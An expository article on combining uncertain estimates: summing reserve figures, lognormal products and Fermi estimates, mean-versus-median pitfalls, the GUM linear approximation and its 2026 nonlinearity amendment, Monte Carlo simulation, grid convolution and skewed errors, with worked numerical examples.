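Gunningham (2021), in *Resource Aggregation*, works through an example with two fields. Field A has low, middle and high estimates of 49, 70 and 91, and field B has 21, 30 and 39. Adding the matching estimates gives 70, 100 and 130. Gunningham also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each field and adds the two. The simulated totals had a P90 of 76, a median of 100 and a P10 of 122.

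In the simulation, the summed low estimate of 70 was the P95, so the total had a 5% chance of being lower. Gunningham says one might have expected P99, presumably because the chance that both fields fall below their low estimates is 10% × 10% = 1%. But the total can also fall below 70 when only one field falls below its low estimate, for example if field A yields 40 and field B yields 29. The range of 70 to 130 covers about 91% of the probability, not 80%. It would cover 93% if the two fields were equally uncertain, but field A is more than twice as uncertain as field B.

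The error grows with the number of projects. McLane, in *Quantifying Uncertainty Related to Aggregation*, calls the summing of proved reserves "mathematically illegitimate" and says the total's conservatism depends partly on how a company defines its projects. Suppose a company has ten independent reservoirs, each with a normal distribution, a median of 10 and a P90 of 7. If they count as ten projects, the proved total is 70. If they count as one project, the company can combine them statistically and report 90.5. The chance of recovering less than 70 is about one in 40,000, although calling that total "proved" implies one in ten.

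There are still sensible reasons for the rule. A statistical total depends on how closely the fields' errors are related, which is often a matter of judgement. SPE warns that ignoring a dependence makes the low total too high and the high total too low, so a company that wanted to report more proved reserves would have a motive to ignore it. Arithmetic sums don't require that judgement, and anyone can check them against the figures for individual fields. Underestimating also does less harm than overestimating in a figure that investors and lenders read as "proved".

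These arguments don't justify using the sums to plan a business, nor do they support the high totals, which err in the other direction. PetroWiki recommends statistical totals for business decisions and risk analysis. JPT's *Petroleum reserves*, a summary of SPE's guidelines in the society's journal, calls statistical totals more reliable for both the proved and the 3P figures, provided they account for correlations.

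Means don't have this problem, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the quantities depend on each other. For example, USGS's mean estimate of 24,625 billion cubic feet for the Pakistani basin is the sum of 7,139 billion and 17,486 billion.

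## Multiplying uncertain factors

Many estimates are products. A rough figure for a town's yearly spending on coffee, for example, is the number of residents times the cups each one buys times the price of a cup. The methods for sums still work, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

ln(X × Y) = ln X + ln Y

where ln is the natural logarithm. If X and Y are independent, their logarithms are too, so convolving the distributions of ln X and ln Y gives the distribution of ln(X × Y). Undoing the logarithm gives the distribution of the product.

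Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be ½, 1 or 2. Their base-2 logarithms are then equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and convolution gives sums of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The product is therefore ¼, ½, 1, 2 or 4, with the same probabilities. This distribution is symmetric around 1 on the log scale, but on the ordinary scale it extends 3 above 1 and only ¾ below it.

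### The rule for lognormal factors

A positive quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. When the factors are independent and lognormal, that sum is normal, so the product is lognormal too. Slob (1994) points out in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* that the product's uncertainty can be worked out with a desk calculator.

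For each factor, take the range between two matching percentiles, such as the quartiles, and let R be its upper end divided by its lower end. The range is ln R wide on the log scale, and the widths of normal ranges with the same coverage add in quadrature. For the product, then,

ln R = √((ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + …)

The median of a lognormal factor is √(lower × upper), where lower and upper are the ends of its range, and the median of the product is the product of the factors' medians. The product's range runs from its median divided by √R to its median times √R, where R is the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end.

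If three factors each have quartiles at half and twice the median, each R is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. Adding the three in quadrature gives 1.386 × √3 = 2.40, so R for the product is e^2.40, or about 11. The square root of 11 is 3.3, which puts the quartiles of the product at about 0.30 and 3.3 times its median. Interval arithmetic gives a range from one eighth to eight times the median, which covers 76% of the probability. This is the same coverage as when three equal normal 50% ranges are summed, because the calculation on the log scale is identical.

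Wider ranges make the gap larger. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes three factors whose 95th percentiles are each 100 times their 5th percentiles. Multiplying the 5th percentiles together and the 95th percentiles together gives a millionfold range for the product, but the correct figure is 100^√3, or about 2,900.

Toxicologists apply the same rule when they set exposure limits. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* estimates the concentration of PCE, a dry-cleaning solvent, that would affect 1 person in 100. The estimate has a median of 0.37 parts per million and depends on two uncertain factors, whose 95th percentiles are 1.89 and 4.3 times their medians. Adding the logs of those ratios in quadrature gives a combined ratio of about 4.9, whereas multiplying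 the ratios gives 8.1. Dividing 0.37 by 4.9 puts the cautious lower bound at about 0.08 parts per million, while dividing by 8.1 would put it at 0.05.

When ranges are narrow, the rule reduces to adding percentage errors in quadrature. Suppose the field's length of 68 to 72 metres and width of 49 to 51 metres are 90% ranges instead of hard limits. The errors are about 2.9% and 2.0%, which combine to 3.5%. The 90% range for the area is then 3,378 to 3,622 square metres, compared with 3,332 to 3,672 by interval arithmetic.

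Division works the same way, because ln(X/Y) = ln X − ln Y and the variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, just as it is for a sum. An example included with *Simple Squiggle*, a program that multiplies and divides lognormal distributions, estimates the cost-effectiveness of prison reform. It divides the cost of a campaign by five other factors to get the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), meaning a year of life in full health. The table lists each input's 90% range and the share of the log-scale variance it contributes.

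| Input | 90% range | Share of the log variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion to $20 billion | 19% |
| Prison population | 1.8 to 2.5 million | 0.4% |
| Proportion by which reform would reduce it | 0.25 to 0.75 | 4% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2 to 5 | 38% |
| Years by which the campaign speeds up reform | 5 to 50 | 19% |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% | 19% |

The result has a median of about $13,800 per QALY and a 90% range of about $1,000 to $190,000. Interval arithmetic gives $43 to $4.4 million, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent use of money from a terrible one. The correct 90% range is still very wide. More precise prison statistics would hardly narrow it, but a better estimate of how bad a year in prison is would help.

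### When one factor is much more uncertain

Suppose someone wants to estimate monthly candyfloss sales in an area. Their 90% ranges are 10,000 to 40,000 portions for one seller's monthly sales and 50 to 8,000 for the number of sellers. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 0.5 million to 320 million portions.

If both factors are lognormal and independent, their medians are √(10,000 × 40,000) = 20,000 portions and √(50 × 8,000) ≈ 632 sellers, so the median total is 12.6 million portions. The upper ends of the two ranges are 4 and 160 times the lower ends. The natural logs of these ratios, 1.39 and 5.08, add in quadrature to 5.26, so the upper end of the total's 90% range is e^5.26, or about 193, times the lower end. Dividing and multiplying the median by √193 ≈ 13.9 gives a range of 0.9 million to 176 million portions.

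The number of sellers supplies about 93% of the variance of the log of the total (5.08² out of 5.26²). Knowing exactly how much a typical seller sells would only narrow the total to between 1 million and 160 million. If a quick count of sellers halved the width of their range on the log scale, to about 180 to 2,250 sellers, the total would be 3 million to 54 million. Because one error is so dominant, interval arithmetic also overstates the range less here than it does with three equally uncertain factors.

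This answer depends on working with logs, but not much on the exact shape of the distributions on the log scale. Distributions that are flat on that scale, with the same 5th and 95th percentiles, give 0.9 million to 180 million. Using a normal distribution on the ordinary scale would change the result much more, putting the median number of sellers at 4,025 instead of 632, with a 5% chance of a negative number. A range this wide should therefore be given with a median.

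### Splitting an estimate into factors

Factors are often not lognormal, but the product of many independent factors still tends towards a lognormal distribution. This is because the log of the product is a sum of many independent terms, which tends towards a normal distribution by the central limit theorem. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021), a blog post on rough calculations that multiply several guesses, gives this as one reason why such calculations work so well.

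Some evidence for this comes from a US Department of Defense model that estimates deaths from stored explosives. In *Uncertainty Modeling Enhancement Concepts in Quantitative Risk Assessment Methodology*, Baker and Tatom replaced the model's lognormal factors with a mixture of normal, lognormal and triangular ones. The simulated results still looked lognormal. In four test cases, the simulated 95th percentiles were 9% to 21% higher than those from formulas that assume a lognormal result, though the formulas also left out some terms. Errors of this size matter little when the inputs are uncertain by factors of three to twenty.

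The quadrature rule also shows when it is worth splitting a guess into factors. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* takes the population of Chile as an example. A direct guess of 1 to 100 million has a width of 2 in base-10 logs, or 4 when squared. Guessing 5 to 30 regions with 0.5 to 5 million people each gives squared widths of 0.6 and 1.0, a total of 1.6. Splitting therefore narrows the range from a ratio of 100 to one of about 18, and the median of 19 million is close to the actual 18 million. One success with a familiar country is a weak test of the method, and splitting gives false precision if people are more overconfident about the factors than about the total.

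### Multiplying cautious values

In risk assessment, analysts sometimes choose a cautious, high value for every factor so that the product will also be cautious. Bogen's *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) shows that the product is then more cautious than any of its inputs. For three equally uncertain lognormal factors, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives the 99.8th percentile of the product. For five, it gives about the 99.99th.

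Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also measures the excess as a ratio of the calculated risk to the true value at the intended percentile. Suppose the 95th percentile of each of three factors is 10 times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the product's median, but the true 95th percentile is only 54 times the median, so the ratio is about 18.5. In the candyfloss example it is only 1.8 (320 million against 176 million). Cullen examined lognormal products and five published simulations, and likewise found the effect dramatic in some cases and modest in others.

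Even if a regulator wants a large safety margin, multiplying high percentiles makes the size of that margin depend on how many factors the analyst used, and readers can't tell from the result how cautious it is.

### Means and medians

The mean of a product is the product of the means if the factors are independent, whatever their distributions. In the example where two factors can each be ½, 1 or 2, each has a mean of 7/6, and the product has a mean of 49/36, or about 1.36. Independence matters here, unlike for the mean of a sum. If the two factors always took the same value, the product would be ¼, 1 or 4, with a mean of 1.75.

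For two independent factors with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the product also has an exact formula:

(σ₁² + m₁²)(σ₂² + m₂²) − m₁²m₂²

This also holds for any distribution with a finite variance. However, if the product's distribution is lopsided, its standard deviation gives little information about where its quartiles are.

The median of a product equals the product of the medians when the factors are independent and their logs are symmetric about their medians, as with lognormal factors, but not in general. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example in which the probability that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor has a mean and median of 0.1, so multiplying the nine means or the nine medians gives one in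 a billion. That is the mean of the product, but its median is about 11 times lower.

In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a probability of one in a billion per star implies about 100 stars with intelligent life and almost no chance of an empty galaxy (about 4 in 10^44). When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. The average over all the draws was still 100 stars, because a minority with very high values offset the many low ones.

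For a lognormal distribution, the gap between mean and median has a simple formula. Let the log be normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, so that the median is 1. The mean is then the integral of e^y times the normal density, which is proportional to e^(−y²/2σ²). Combining the exponents gives

y − y²/2σ² = σ²/2 − (y − σ²)²/2σ²

The second term on the right describes a normal curve with the same spread, centred on σ² instead of 0, so the area under it is unchanged and the mean is e^(σ²/2). For any lognormal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the log.

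In the example of three factors with quartiles at half and twice their medians, σ for the product is 1.78 and the mean is 4.9 times the median, which is above the upper quartile of 3.3 times the median. For the candyfloss, σ is 1.60 and the median is 12.6 million portions, so the mean is 45 million. Actual sales have a 79% chance of falling below that mean.

The gap can be far larger. Sandberg and colleagues also collected published estimates for the Drake equation, a product of seven factors that gives the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. They repeatedly picked one published value for each factor at random and multiplied the seven values. The results had a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, and 30% were below 1.

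A "best estimate" can be a mean or a median, and it matters which. The NASA paper *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives the example of a component with an estimated 50 failures per million hours and a 95th percentile nine times its median. If 50 is the median, the mean is 122. If 50 is the mean, the median is only about 20, and increasing the uncertainty shifts most of the distribution towards lower failure rates. Britton and colleagues therefore recommend treating the estimate as a median.

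The explosives model, by contrast, had treated its estimates as medians, although some of the people who developed the underlying formulas had intended them as means. Baker and Tatom report that correcting this cut the calculated risks in the four test cases by 41% to 94%. Neither choice is right for every estimate, because an average from failure records is a mean, while a judgement that is as likely to be too high as too low is a median.

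The mean is also very sensitive to errors in the ranges, because σ is squared in the exponent. Britton and colleagues warn that experts who are asked for 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the quartiles. If the endpoints of both candyfloss ranges were actually quartiles, the median would still be 12.6 million portions, but the mean would rise from 45 million to about 25 billion, or three portions for every person on Earth. The mean is the right summary for anyone interested in the expected total, but for wide ranges it depends mostly on a tail that nobody has observed.

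### Dividing by an uncertain factor

Dividing by the mean of an uncertain number does not generally give the mean of the quotient. If Y is equally likely to be ½, 1 or 2, its mean is 7/6, and one divided by that mean is about 0.86. But 1/Y is also equally likely to be ½, 1 or 2, so its mean is 7/6, or about 1.17. When the two numbers are positive and independent, dividing by the mean of an uncertain divisor gives a result that is too low on average.

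For a lognormal divisor, the result is e^(−σ²) times the correct value. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the errors in the first three rows of the table, which match the formula. The last two rows apply the formula to wider ranges.

| Upper end of the 90% range ÷ lower end | Mean ÷ median | Shortfall from dividing by the mean |
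|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.002 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 99% |

The post's main example divides the number of stars in the galaxy by the number of stars per habitable planet. Dividing the means gives 100 million habitable planets, whereas dividing the distributions gives a mean of 3.5 billion and a median of 220 million.

Medians are easier to work with, because the median of a ratio of independent lognormals is the ratio of their medians. Inverting the ratio also inverts its median, so the prison campaign's median of $13,800 per QALY implies a median of 1/13,800 QALYs per dollar. Means don't invert this way. The mean cost is about $49,000 per QALY, but the mean number of QALYs per dollar corresponds to about $3,900 per QALY. The second figure is the relevant one for a fixed budget, since the expected benefit is the budget times the mean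 number of QALYs per dollar.

### When the lognormal is a poor choice

If the upper end of a 90% range is only twice the lower end, the choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution hardly matters, since their means differ by less than 4%. For wider ranges, a lognormal is a sensible default for positive quantities with no upper limit, such as populations or prices, but a bad choice in several other cases.

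The lognormal rule can't cover a factor that might be zero, because zero has no logarithm. One of the Pakistani shale units, for example, has a 50% chance of containing no recoverable gas. The planner can give the product a 50% chance of being zero and use the lognormal rule for the other 50%. Fitting a single lognormal to the whole range would replace the chance of no gas with a chance of a small positive amount.

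Profits and other quantities that can be negative have no logarithm below zero either. A scale with an arbitrary zero causes a similar problem. *Making better estimates with scarce information* gives the example of a town where the 5th and 95th percentiles of temperature are 0.1 °C and 30 °C. Their ratio of 300 suggests a very lopsided distribution, but in kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio is only 1.1.

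Probabilities and proportions cannot exceed 1, but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. The prison example uses a lognormal for the chance of success, which is harmless because a range of 1% to 10% leaves almost no probability above 1. A lognormal with a median of 0.3 and a 95th percentile of 0.9 would have 3.6% of its probability above 1. Baker and Tatom list this problem among the faults of the explosives model.

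*Integrated probabilistic risk assessment for nanoparticles* uses a logistic-normal distribution for the proportion of silica in food that is in the form of nanoparticles, which has a median of 0.5 and a 95th percentile of 0.8. In this distribution, the odds, p/(1 − p), are lognormal instead of the proportion p itself. The odds here have a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 4, and any positive odds convert to a proportion between 0 and 1. The quadrature rule for range ratios is not exact when one factor has this distribution, so the product is usually calculated by simulation.

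## Other formulas: linear approximation and simulation

Many results are neither plain sums nor plain products. The power a resistor gives off as heat, for example, depends on the square of the voltage and on a resistance that changes with temperature. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (GUM) has an approximate formula for such cases. Simulation and convolution on a grid take more computing but make fewer assumptions.

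### The GUM formula

Over a short enough stretch, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line. If the errors in the inputs are small, one can therefore treat the result as if it changed in proportion to each of them. Let the slope c₁ be the change in the result for each unit of change in the first input while the other inputs stay the same (in calculus, the partial derivative). Then

y ≈ f(x₁, x₂, …) + c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + …

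where f is the formula, x₁ and x₂ are the best estimates of the inputs, and δ₁ and δ₂ are their errors. The uncertain part is now a sum. Multiplying an error by c multiplies its standard deviation by the size of c, so adding independent errors in quadrature gives

u(y) = √((c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + …)

where u₁ and u₂ are the standard deviations of the inputs. JCGM adds a further term for each pair of inputs whose errors are correlated.

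When the result is a plain sum, every slope is 1 and the formula reduces to adding the standard deviations in quadrature. In one of JCGM's examples, the average of repeated voltmeter readings has a standard deviation of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's accuracy limits of ±15 microvolts, which JCGM treats as hard limits, contribute a standard deviation of 8.7 microvolts. The combined standard deviation is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

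The resistor needs the slopes. Its power is

P = V² / (R₀ × (1 + α(t − t₀)))

where V is the voltage, R₀ the resistance at a reference temperature t₀, α the fraction by which the resistance rises per degree, and t the actual temperature. JCGM works out the slopes in symbols. The table uses invented values, with a reference temperature of 20 °C.

| Input | Estimate | Standard deviation | Slope | Slope × standard deviation (W) | Share of the variance |
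|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 V | 0.1 V | 0.333 W per V | 0.033 | 71% |
| R₀ | 50 Ω | 0.5 Ω | −0.033 W per Ω | 0.017 | 18% |
| α | 0.004 per °C | 0.0001 per °C | −69 W per (1/°C) | 0.007 | 3% |
| t | 70 °C | 2 °C | −0.0056 W per °C | 0.011 | 8% |

The estimated power is 100 / (50 × 1.2) = 1.667 W, and the contributions in the fifth column combine in quadrature to 0.040 W. If the result is roughly normal, its IQR is 1.64 to 1.69 W.

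The voltage and the resistance are both uncertain by 1%, but the voltage contributes four times as much variance because the formula squares it. A 1% error in V changes the power by about 2%. In any product of powers, a small relative error in a variable is multiplied by its exponent, so a 1% error in the radius of a ball gives an error of about 3% in its volume.

Finding the slopes doesn't require calculus. JCGM's alternative is to recalculate the result with one input raised by its standard deviation, then with that input lowered by the same amount, and halve the difference. Here 10.1 V gives 1.7002 W and 9.9 V gives 1.6335 W, so half the difference is 0.033 W, which matches the table.

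### Curved formulas

The straight-line approximation fails when the formula bends noticeably within the range of the errors. JCGM's example is a device that measures the height of a column of liquid but may lean away from the vertical. If the device leans by an angle β and reads a length l, the height is

h = l cos β

Suppose the reading is exactly 1,000 mm, and the angle has a best estimate of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. The slope of the cosine is zero at that estimate, so the GUM formula gives a height of 1,000 mm with no uncertainty from the tilt. But a lean to either side makes the reading too long, so the errors cannot cancel.

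For small angles, cos β is close to 1 − β²/2. The average of β² is the variance of the angle, 0.01, so the average of cos β is about 0.995 and the mean height is 995 mm. The standard deviation of the height is about 7 mm. If the device can lean in any direction, not just within one plane, the correction doubles and the mean height is 990 mm. Tilts are usually much smaller. With a standard deviation of 1 degree in one plane, the correction would be only 0.15 mm.

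The same argument works for other formulas. Instead of a straight line, one fits a parabola to the curve, which shifts the mean of the result by

½ × (s₁u₁² + s₂u₂² + …)

where s₁ is the rate at which the slope for the first input changes (the second derivative). For the tilted device, s is −1,000 mm, so the shift is ½ × (−1,000) × 0.01 = −5 mm. For the resistor, the shift is only 0.0004 W, about 1% of the standard deviation.

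Applying this correction means choosing the mean as the estimate. The most probable height of the column is still 1,000 mm, the median is 997.7 mm and the IQR is 993.4 to 999.5 mm. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, concedes that the most probable value may be closer to the truth than the mean. He argues that the GUM relies on means and standard deviations because one can build ranges from them and carry them into further calculations fairly easily.

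Even the parabola can be a poor approximation when a formula curves sharply. In the candyfloss example, the log of total sales is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the total is e raised to that log. The GUM formula gives the median, 12.6 million portions, as its estimate. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 29 million, still well below the true mean of 45 million.

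### The 2026 amendment

The JCGM working group in charge of the GUM, convened by Walter Bich, found that the guide had treated curved formulas inconsistently. A note in the main text adds second-order terms to the standard deviation but does not correct the estimate. The appendix on the tilted device and a worked example on electrical resistance correct both. Someone who followed only the main text would have reported the column's height as 1,000 mm with a standard deviation of 7 mm, although the column cannot be taller than 1,000 mm if the reading is exact.

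When Bich raised the matter in January 2025, other committee members objected, according to the minutes (JCGM, *27th Meeting*, 2025). Erik Oehlenschlaeger, who represents an international body for laboratory accreditation, worried that 10,000 calibration laboratories might have to recalculate their uncertainties. Mercè Ferrés Hernández of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) asked why a document in use since 2008 needed an urgent correction. She also pointed out that the change was technical and would need formal approval from JCGM's member organisations.

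Bich replied that the effect on laboratories would be minimal, because routine calibrations typically leave out the higher-order terms. The resistor example supports this, since the correction shrinks with the square of the input uncertainties and soon becomes negligible. His reply is less reassuring for a laboratory whose formula is noticeably nonlinear. The GUM already required such a laboratory to include higher-order terms in its uncertainty, so if it left them out, its results needed recalculating anyway.

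JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a short committee draft from July 2025, adds a note to the clause on calculating the estimate. The note adds the second-order term above when the formula is markedly curved and its inputs are independent and normally distributed. The draft also rewrites a paragraph in the example on calibrating a gauge, where the correction is zero. It leaves the formula for the standard deviation unchanged.

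By the committee's next meeting, members had commented on the draft and its final circulation was under way (JCGM, *28th Meeting*, 2026). The amendment, ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), came out in July 2026 as a three-page document subtitled "Nonlinearity in measurement models". It is the first amendment to the GUM in thirty years.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation avoids slopes and parabolas altogether. JCGM described the method in a 2008 supplement to the GUM, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology reissued as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The steps are:

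1. Choose the number of draws, for example 10,000.
2. Draw a random value for each input from its distribution. If some inputs depend on each other, draw those together.
3. Put the values into the formula and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 results, then sort them from lowest to highest.
5. Take the mean of the results as the estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty. The 2,500th and 7,500th results in the sorted list are the quartiles.

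To draw from a distribution, a computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and look up the value at that percentile. Suppose the durations of the building project's two stages are normally distributed with quartiles at 8 and 12 months, and the computer picks 0.62 and 0.17. The 62nd percentile of the first stage is 10.9 months and the 17th percentile of the second is 7.2 months, so this draw gives a total of 18.1 months.

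Another run of the program gives slightly different quartiles, and one can work out how different. Each draw has a 25% chance of falling below the true lower quartile. The number of draws that do so therefore has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 43

which is 0.43% of the draws. To turn this percentage into a distance, one divides it by the probability density at the quartile. For a normal distribution that density is 0.318 per standard deviation, and 0.0043/0.318 is about 0.014. A quartile from 10,000 draws is therefore uncertain by about 0.014 standard deviations. For the two-stage project this is 0.06 months, or less than two days.

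Halving the sampling error takes four times as many draws. Extreme percentiles are harder to estimate precisely because few draws land near them. With 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the sampling error is 0.027 standard deviations for the 97.5th percentile and 0.094 for the 99.9th. The number of draws needed for a given precision does not depend on the number of inputs.

The minutes of the January 2025 meeting call simulation the "gold standard" because it gives correct results for any formula and any distributions. Simulation needs no derivatives, which can be difficult to derive for a complicated formula, and it produces percentiles directly. The GUM formula requires assuming a shape for the result, normally a bell curve or something close to it. That assumption fails if the result is lopsided or if a single non-normal input dominates.

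The supplement still treats the GUM formula as the primary method wherever it can be shown to apply, for example by comparing its answer with a simulation's. It also describes simulation as "never exact", whereas the GUM formula is exact for a small class of problems, such as sums of independent normal errors. Simulating the standard deviation of a sum or a difference would only add noise.

Simulation, like the other methods, cannot correct wrong inputs. Suppose the planner's stages are really twice as uncertain as the quartiles of 8 and 12 months imply. A simulation of the total will still give an IQR of about 17.2 to 22.8 months, and that range will contain the true total only 26% of the time. Going from ten thousand draws to ten million makes the endpoints more precise but leaves the coverage at 26%.

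A missing input causes the same kind of problem. JCGM notes that the resistor's temperature might be uneven, or that its resistance might depend on air pressure. The formula for the power includes neither effect, so a simulation of that formula leaves them out too.

The supplement's method also does not use anything known about the result from other sources. If the tube holding the column of liquid is 997 mm tall, the simulation still gives a 56% probability to heights above that. Bich therefore calls simulation the authoritative method only when there is no prior knowledge about the quantity.

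### Convolution on a grid

A computer can also compute a convolution without random numbers. It divides each input's distribution into bins and gives each bin a value and a probability. It then combines every bin of one input with every bin of the other, as with the faces of two dice.

The difficulty is that the number of bins multiplies with each input. Two inputs with 100 bins each give 10,000 combinations, three give a million, and five give ten billion. If the calculation is a sum and all the bins have the same spacing, many combinations share the same total. Two sets of 100 values then have only 199 different sums, just as the 36 combinations of two dice have only 11 totals. For a product, the bins can be evenly spaced on the log scale instead. But a formula that mixes sums and products rarely keeps its values evenly spaced, so the program has to merge bins after each step.

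Andrade, Stern and Pereira (2018), in *Bayesian test of significance for conditional independence*, describe two ways to group values into bins. They needed repeated convolutions to measure the evidence for a hypothesis with several independent parts. One method, from Williamson and Downs (1990), groups values that lie within the same interval. The other, from Kaplan and Lin (1987), groups values so that every new bin has the same probability.

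The two-stage project is small enough to show both. If each stage takes 7, 9, 11 or 13 months with equal probability, there are 16 equally likely totals:

14, 16, 16, 18, 18, 18, 20, 20, 20, 20, 22, 22, 22, 24, 24, 26

Averaging the 16 combinations in groups of four gives four bins of equal probability again, at 16, 19, 21 and 24 months. A third stage then needs only 16 combinations instead of 64. The mean is still 20 months, but the variance falls from 10 to 8.5 because averaging discards the differences within each group. Using more bins reduces this loss.

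Merging by stretches of the axis can instead keep a lower and an upper bound. For example, three of the 16 totals lie below the stretch from 17 to 19 months and three lie within it, so the probability that the project is finished by any date in that stretch is between 19% and 38%. These bounds show how much precision merging has lost, but they can widen with every further step. Equal-probability bins give a single answer. Andrade and colleagues also point out that one can make these bins smaller in whichever part of the distribution matters most, such as a tail. They tried both methods on the product of two lognormal factors, for which the exact answer is known.

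Convolution on a grid has no sampling error, which makes it attractive for small probabilities. However, it combines two quantities at a time and assumes that they are independent, so it gives wrong results when the same input appears twice. For example, the first stage's share of the project's total time is A/(A + B). Convolving A with A + B would treat them as unrelated, which is the mistake that interval arithmetic makes with the same formula. Simulation avoids this because each draw uses one value of A throughout.

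### The methods on one problem

Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, test the methods on the formula

Y = A² + B²

This simplified version of a real calibration problem gives the power that a microwave meter loses to reflection. The problem is one of sixteen worked examples in JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2024), a draft companion volume to the GUM. A and B are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best estimate of B is 0, and Bich and Pennecchi try three estimates of A.

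All results in the table are in millionths, and the second and third columns give the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. Bich and Pennecchi found that the second-order values in the third column match the simulation and the exact solution. The fourth column is based on a normal distribution for the result, which a user of the GUM formula would assume.

| Estimate of A | GUM formula | With second-order terms | IQR from the GUM formula | Exact IQR |
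|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0 | 50 ± 50 | 0 to 0 | 14 to 69 |
| 0.010 | 100 ± 100 | 150 ± 112 | 33 to 167 | 66 to 208 |
| 0.050 | 2,500 ± 500 | 2,550 ± 502 | 2,163 to 2,837 | 2,198 to 2,875 |

The GUM formula underestimates the mean by 50 in every row. In the last row that hardly matters, because the standard deviation is ten times that amount. In the first row both slopes are zero, so the formula gives a loss of zero with no uncertainty. But squares cannot be negative, so any error in A or B can only raise the result.

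The second-order terms give the right mean and standard deviation in all three rows, but the quartiles also depend on the shape of the distribution. For the first row, a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50 would have quartiles at 16 and 84 instead of 14 and 69. It would also put 16% of the probability below zero, although the quantity can't be negative.

Simulation handles the first row without special treatment. With 10,000 draws, the lower quartile is 14.4, give or take 0.3, and the upper quartile is 69.3, give or take 0.9. Even a very coarse grid does well. Dividing the distributions of A² and B² into ten equally probable bins each, and representing each bin by its median, gives 100 sums with quartiles of 14.4 and 66.1. The upper quartile is about 5% too low because a single value represents the whole top bin, which covers everything from the 90th percentile upwards.

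## Skewed errors

Delays and costs usually have skewed distributions, which stretch further on one side of the median than on the other. Suppose a project faces ten independent delays, each exponentially distributed with a mean of one month, so that short delays are the most likely and long ones are occasional. Each delay has a median of 0.69 months and quartiles of 0.29 and 1.39 months.

Adding the medians gives a total of 6.9 months, and adding the quartiles gives a range of 2.9 to 13.9 months. Convolution gives a median of 9.7 months and quartiles of 7.7 and 11.9. The summed median is therefore below the true lower quartile, and the total has an 84% chance of exceeding 6.9 months. The summed range is also too wide. It contains the total 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a true interquartile range, and nearly all totals outside it are above 13.9 months.

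### Why medians do not add

Means add, so the mean total is 10 months, but medians generally don't. On average, five of the ten delays exceed their medians, by a mean of 1 month each, and five fall short, by a mean of 0.39 months each. The long delays add 5 months and the short ones subtract 1.9, so the mean total is 3.1 months above the sum of the medians.

The gap between the mean total and the sum of the medians grows in proportion to the number of delays, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The chance that the total falls below the sum of the medians therefore drops from 40% for two delays to 16% for ten and less than 2% for forty. For two inputs with distributions of any shape, the chance is at least 25%, because both fall below their medians a quarter of the time. Barlow (2003) points out this limit in *Asymmetric Systematic Errors*.

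Many scientists quote the most probable value instead of the median, but these values don't add either. In *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, D'Agostini takes two independent quantities that each lie between −1 and 1, with a triangular density that peaks at 0.5. Their sum is most likely to be about 0.45, below the most likely value of either quantity alone. Adding the peaks overstates the total because each density has its longer tail on the low side.

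If some inputs have long upper tails and others have long lower tails, the mistakes partly cancel. This doesn't help planners much, because delays are mostly skewed in the same direction.

### Adding upper and lower errors separately

Physicists often report skewed results with two errors. For example, the ATLAS experiment at CERN gives the width of the Higgs boson as 4.5 (+3.3, −2.5) MeV, which means a 68% range of 2.0 to 7.8 MeV. Unequal errors can arise when a physicist recalculates a result with an uncertain setting raised and then lowered by one standard deviation, and the result moves further one way than the other.

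Physicists commonly combine such results by adding the central values and adding the upper and lower errors separately in quadrature. Barlow and colleagues could not find a reference for this method and call it "obviously wrong". If N independent errors all have the same upper error σ₊ and lower error σ₋, the method gives total errors of √N × σ₊ and √N × σ₋, so the total is as lopsided as each input however large N is. But by the central limit theorem, the total must approach a symmetric normal distribution as N grows.

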